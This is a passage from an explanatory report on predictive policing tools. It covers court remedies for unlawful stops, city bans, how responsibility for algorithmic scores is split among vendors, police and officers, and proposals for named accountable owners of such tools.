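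The settlement was unusually complete, but only the plaintiffs received money, and many more people had been on the list. Because the case rested on what the deputies did at people's homes, no court had to decide whether the score was accurate or whether police may rank residents. A sheriff who used the same score to choose whom to watch from a parked car would be much harder to sue, since the people on the list might never find out.

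Defendants in US criminal cases can ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful stop. In *United States v. Curry*, the Richmond case about men stopped after gunfire, prosecutors could not use the gun officers had found. The remedy helps only people who were carrying something incriminating, and it may not apply when a computer error led to the stop or arrest. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the mistake was isolated negligence.

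A prosecutor could say the same about one wrong flag. A defendant would have a better argument if they could prove that the agency knew most of its flags were wrong. But proving this requires the agency's records, and parallel construction can keep even the existence of a flag out of the case file.

### What city bans have stopped

A ban works even if no resident discovers a score. Santa Cruz passed the first in the United States in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021. The bans changed little at first, because the Santa Cruz police chief had already suspended PredPol in 2017 and Oakland's police had turned it down years earlier. They mainly prevent a later chief from adopting predictive policing without a public vote, which is useful because vendors keep offering forecasts under new names.

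A city ban binds only the city's own police, not a county sheriff, a state patrol or the Border Patrol, all of which may stop drivers on the same streets. If the ban covers only software that forecasts crime, it also does not cover a tool like ELITE, which estimates where people live.

### Who is responsible for a prediction

When something goes wrong, several people can each truthfully say that they controlled only part of the process.

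| Who | What they decide | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor or in-house developer | Data, form of the model, default settings | How the system reaches a score and how often it is wrong |
| Police leadership | Whether to use the tool, rules, staffing, what to publish | Why the benefit justifies the errors |
| Analyst | Which outputs to check, pass on or hold back | Why a particular flag reached an officer |
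| Officer | Whether to visit, stop, search or arrest | What they saw and knew at the time |

If a vendor treats how its model works as a trade secret and will not tell the police, the chief cannot weigh the model's errors and the analyst cannot explain a flag. Police have the most influence over a vendor before they sign a contract, so researchers quoted in Northumbria University's *Research on a new government standard to increase transparency* want contracts to require suppliers to disclose how an algorithm works, what data it uses and how well it performs.

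A police force can lack information about its models even without vendor secrecy. Avon and Somerset built its models in house, but Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff, found that in some instances a single person might be creating the models. If that person leaves without documenting the work, the force can know as little about its own model as it would about a company's.

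Liberty's petition *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks that every AI-assisted decision have "a named, accountable human behind it", with clear consequences for misuse. In one sense British police forces already have such a person, because the government holds each chief constable responsible for how their force uses AI. But a chief constable cannot know about every score, so under Liberty's proposal the named person would have to be someone lower in the force.

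The sergeant who pulled Kyle Olson over is the obvious person to name as responsible for the Montana stop. He could answer for the stop but not for the financial data behind the tip. If he alone were named, whoever had chosen the system would escape blame, as happened after the wrong facial match in Detroit.

Consequences for individual officers could also make them more likely to follow the software. Following a high score was already the safer choice for the officers in Marciniak's study, and it would be safer still if their names were on the decision. To avoid this, a force would have to treat a reasoned override as good work even when it later turns out to be wrong. It would also have to look as critically at officers who accept wrong scores without checking them as at officers who override scores.

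Liberty's rule might not have helped Pegram, because he could not identify any decision made about him, even though his details were in the app. Bristol's social workers faced a similar gap, because a child who does not appear on a list is not the subject of any decision. In both cases, someone should be responsible for the tool itself, regardless of how anyone uses a particular score.

DARAT's register entry names such an owner, although that person would not decide individual cases. An owner needs the power to switch the tool off and a duty to keep its code, test results and reasons for changes. The duty should belong to a post because people move on. Davies has retired, and Marsh now runs the College of Policing. In Bristol, an owner with these duties would have had to approve the switch to police data alone and record in 2023 why the models were ending. Social Finance could then have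 tested the code and questioned the owner.
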